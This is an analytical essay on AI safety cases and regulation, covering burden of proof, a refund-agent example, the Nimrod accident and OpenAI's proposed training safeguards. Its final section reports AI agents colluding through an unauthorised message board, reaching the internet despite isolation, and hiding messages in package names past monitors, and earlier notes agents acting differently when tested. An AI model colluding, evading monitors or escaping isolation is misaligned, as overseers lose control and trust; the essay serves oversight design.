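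Safety cases can also shift the burden of proof. Normally, a product stays on the market unless an official shows that it is dangerous or illegal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. If a law requires a regulator to accept that explanation before release, a developer that can't give a convincing one has to wait.

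Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a law allows an agent to exceed its authority in at most one run in 1,000, and the agent has no failures in 300 test runs. By the 3/*n* rule, its true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%. On the same evidence, a regulator could not prove a breach and a developer could not prove compliance, so whichever has the burden of proof loses.

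In August 2026, OpenAI voluntarily accepted something like this burden. Help Net Security reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". The EU code also imposes part of this burden, because a signatory has to justify its decision in the Model Report, but the signatory doesn't need the AI Office to agree before releasing the model.

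### A short safety case for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants to let an AI agent approve refunds. Its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Unauthorised refunds will cost the shop no more than €10,000 before staff stop the agent |
| Argument | The payment system limits the agent to €5,000 a day, and staff find unauthorised refunds by the end of the next day, so the loss can't exceed two days' refunds |
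| Evidence | Testers with the agent's credentials couldn't exceed the limit; staff found all 50 false refunds that testers had planted |
| Assumptions | The agent has no other way to move money; it can't change the limit or the records; staff check the refunds every day |

A reviewer might ask about weekends and learn that nobody works then. If false refunds began on Friday morning, staff wouldn't find them until Monday evening, and the loss could reach €20,000. The shop could add weekend checks or reduce the limit to €2,500 a day. The reviewer might also point out that, by the 3/*n* rule, staff who found all 50 planted refunds could still be missing up to 6% of false refunds, so the shop should run more trials with different kinds.

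The list of assumptions is useful against failures that nobody has predicted, because the shop doesn't have to imagine every reason the agent might misbehave. It only has to keep the assumptions true and reconsider the case when one changes. If the shop later lets the agent issue gift cards, for example, the agent has another way to move money and the old case no longer holds.

This safety case doesn't depend on whether the agent is aligned, because the payment limit holds even if the agent tries to cheat. If the shop removed the limit, it would need evidence that the agent wouldn't cheat. Tests may not provide good evidence of this, because the agent may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and the tests may not represent real use. Safety cases are therefore easiest to write for agents with narrow permissions. For an agent that can run code and use the internet freely, the developer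 would have to rely much more on alignment, for which the evidence is weakest.

### The Nimrod and the record elsewhere

Safety cases come from industries where accidents can kill many people. Sujan et al. (2016) report that operators of petrochemical facilities, among others, must submit one to a regulator, and that these industries accept safety cases as a way to show disciplined control of risk. But Sujan et al. also cite criticism that poor safety cases encouraged a "tick-box" approach and contributed to accidents, and studies that found little evidence that safety cases work as a tool of regulatory oversight.

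In the best-known failure, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the accident, explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had touched an exposed hot pipe.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, found that the case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Risktec's *The folly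 of ‘paper safety’* adds that there had been earlier incidents and warning signs.

An independent adviser and plenty of time therefore don't make a safety case good. The people who wrote this one already believed the conclusion, and they treated the work as paperwork. AI developers could make the same mistake with less excuse, because a new model has no 30-year record. They also have much less time. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a safety case that took four years would describe a model many generations old.

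### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI proposed a version of safety cases for training on 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

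*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI has to activate a plan for pausing all affected runs. It must also publish its findings after investigating a serious misalignment incident.

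The dissenting report is probably the best idea, because nobody writing the Nimrod's safety case had the job of disagreeing. The plan for pausing runs also gives the stated assumptions a practical effect. But the author, the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI, and the employees' account of ignored warnings suggests how launch dates can affect such decisions. thezvi would also give the board and technical staff a veto, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management.

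thezvi also worries that the guidelines rely too much on enumeration. A developer could complete every item and still not have shown that the remaining risk is acceptable. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model's propensities, and the next attempt may succeed.

The guidelines are also narrow in scope. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. In November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that models now had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and then to release.

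By 1 December, OpenAI had gone further and proposed that all companies prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model was about to cross a set capability threshold. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds, and without an enforcer the burden of proof hasn't really shifted to companies.

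### One-sided arguments and overmatched regulators

A safety case tends to be one-sided because its author wants a particular answer. A developer that runs twenty tests and reports only the eighteen that went well may mislead readers without making a false statement. A law could require the developer to register its tests in advance, report all of them and include the strongest evidence against its claim. The regulator could also choose someone to write a dissent and pay them with fees from developers, as it could for auditors. These measures wouldn't remove the bias, but a case that contained both sides would be much easier to judge than the usual system card.

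The objection that regulators can't judge safety cases at all is harder to answer. The number of cases is probably manageable. If 15 developers each submitted six cases a year, and each case took three people four weeks, the agency would need about 24 full-time reviewers. But the reviewers would have to be experts, and developers want to hire the same people. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

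The burden of proof helps because a regulator who doesn't understand a case can reject it and ask for a clearer one. She can also test some of the assumptions without being an expert. Anyone could have asked the refund agent's owner about weekends, for example. With claims about alignment, though, a reviewer might fully understand the argument and still be unable to tell whether the evidence was good enough. She would then have to refuse the case or rely on the developer's judgement. Refusing could stop most frontier training, so an agency would be under great pressure to rely on the developer.

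### Agents that use an unauthorised channel

The Hugging Face attack is a good test of these devices, because the agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board on a package service they were allowed to use for other purposes. Several texts from 2025 had wording that might have applied to this coordination.

| Text | Relevant wording | What it would have required before the attack |
|---|---|---|
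| EU code, list of propensities | "colluding" with other AI systems | Considering the possibility as a source of risk |
| EU code, open-ended testing | Testing for unexpected behaviours | Some open-ended testing, but not necessarily with groups of agents |
| EU code, sandboxes | Reducing the risk that a model copies out its own weights | Isolation, but for a different purpose |
| EU code, reassessment | Near misses that materially undermine the reasons for accepting a risk | A new assessment, if the developer recognised the near miss |
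| California's SB 53 | Risks from models that circumvent oversight during internal use | A published approach and periodic summaries |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | 31 risks, mostly in generated text | Nothing |

The word "colluding" comes closest to describing the behaviour, but it would have changed little because the code doesn't require a test for collusion. One of OpenAI's teams had also seen an agent use the board and reach the internet in late May, so OpenAI didn't need a better test to discover the board.

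The reassessment clause is therefore the best candidate. The team's observations fit the code's definition of a near miss and contradicted any claim that the agents were isolated. A developer that took the clause seriously would have started a new assessment about six weeks before the attack. But the clause works only if someone recognises the near miss, and the leaders who handled OpenAI's response in early July still hadn't understood how significant the board was. The AI Office couldn't have forced a reassessment either, because it had no enforcement powers yet.

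The developer might also argue that the clause didn't apply to a test. The code covers the whole life of a model, including development. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk processes to models deployed externally, and to models deployed internally only in some cases where the risk is that they circumvent oversight. OpenAI could claim that an evaluation is neither an external nor an internal deployment. Even on the strictest reading, none of these texts expressly required anyone to stop the run in May or June.

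OpenAI's September guidelines would have done better in one respect. A safety case for the evaluation would presumably have assumed that the agents couldn't reach the internet or contact each other, and the discovery in May would have refuted both assumptions. But the guidelines' automatic pause might not have helped. It applies when nobody responds to an alert in time, and in June the on-call staff did respond and advised that the run could continue. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from, which is a useful test for a failure that OpenAI already knows about.

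A more general rule would define what the agents may do and treat everything else as a warning:

*Before a run, the developer shall list every connection, credential and service that its agents may use, and the purpose of each. If an agent uses anything else, or uses a listed item for another purpose, the developer shall stop the run. It may restart the run only after a named person outside the team has explained the event in writing and revised the safety case.*

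The drafter could have written this rule without thinking of a message board, but she would have needed the words about purpose, because a rule that listed only services would have allowed the agents to use the package service. Those words are the hardest to enforce. A monitor can easily detect a connection to an unlisted address, but a message hidden in the name of a software package may look like ordinary work. Monitors may also stop so many harmless runs that staff begin to approve restarts without reading the explanations. A developer could also weaken the rule by describing purposes broadly. If the developer listed the package service's purpose as "supporting the agents' work", the agents could leave each other messages there without breaking the rule.
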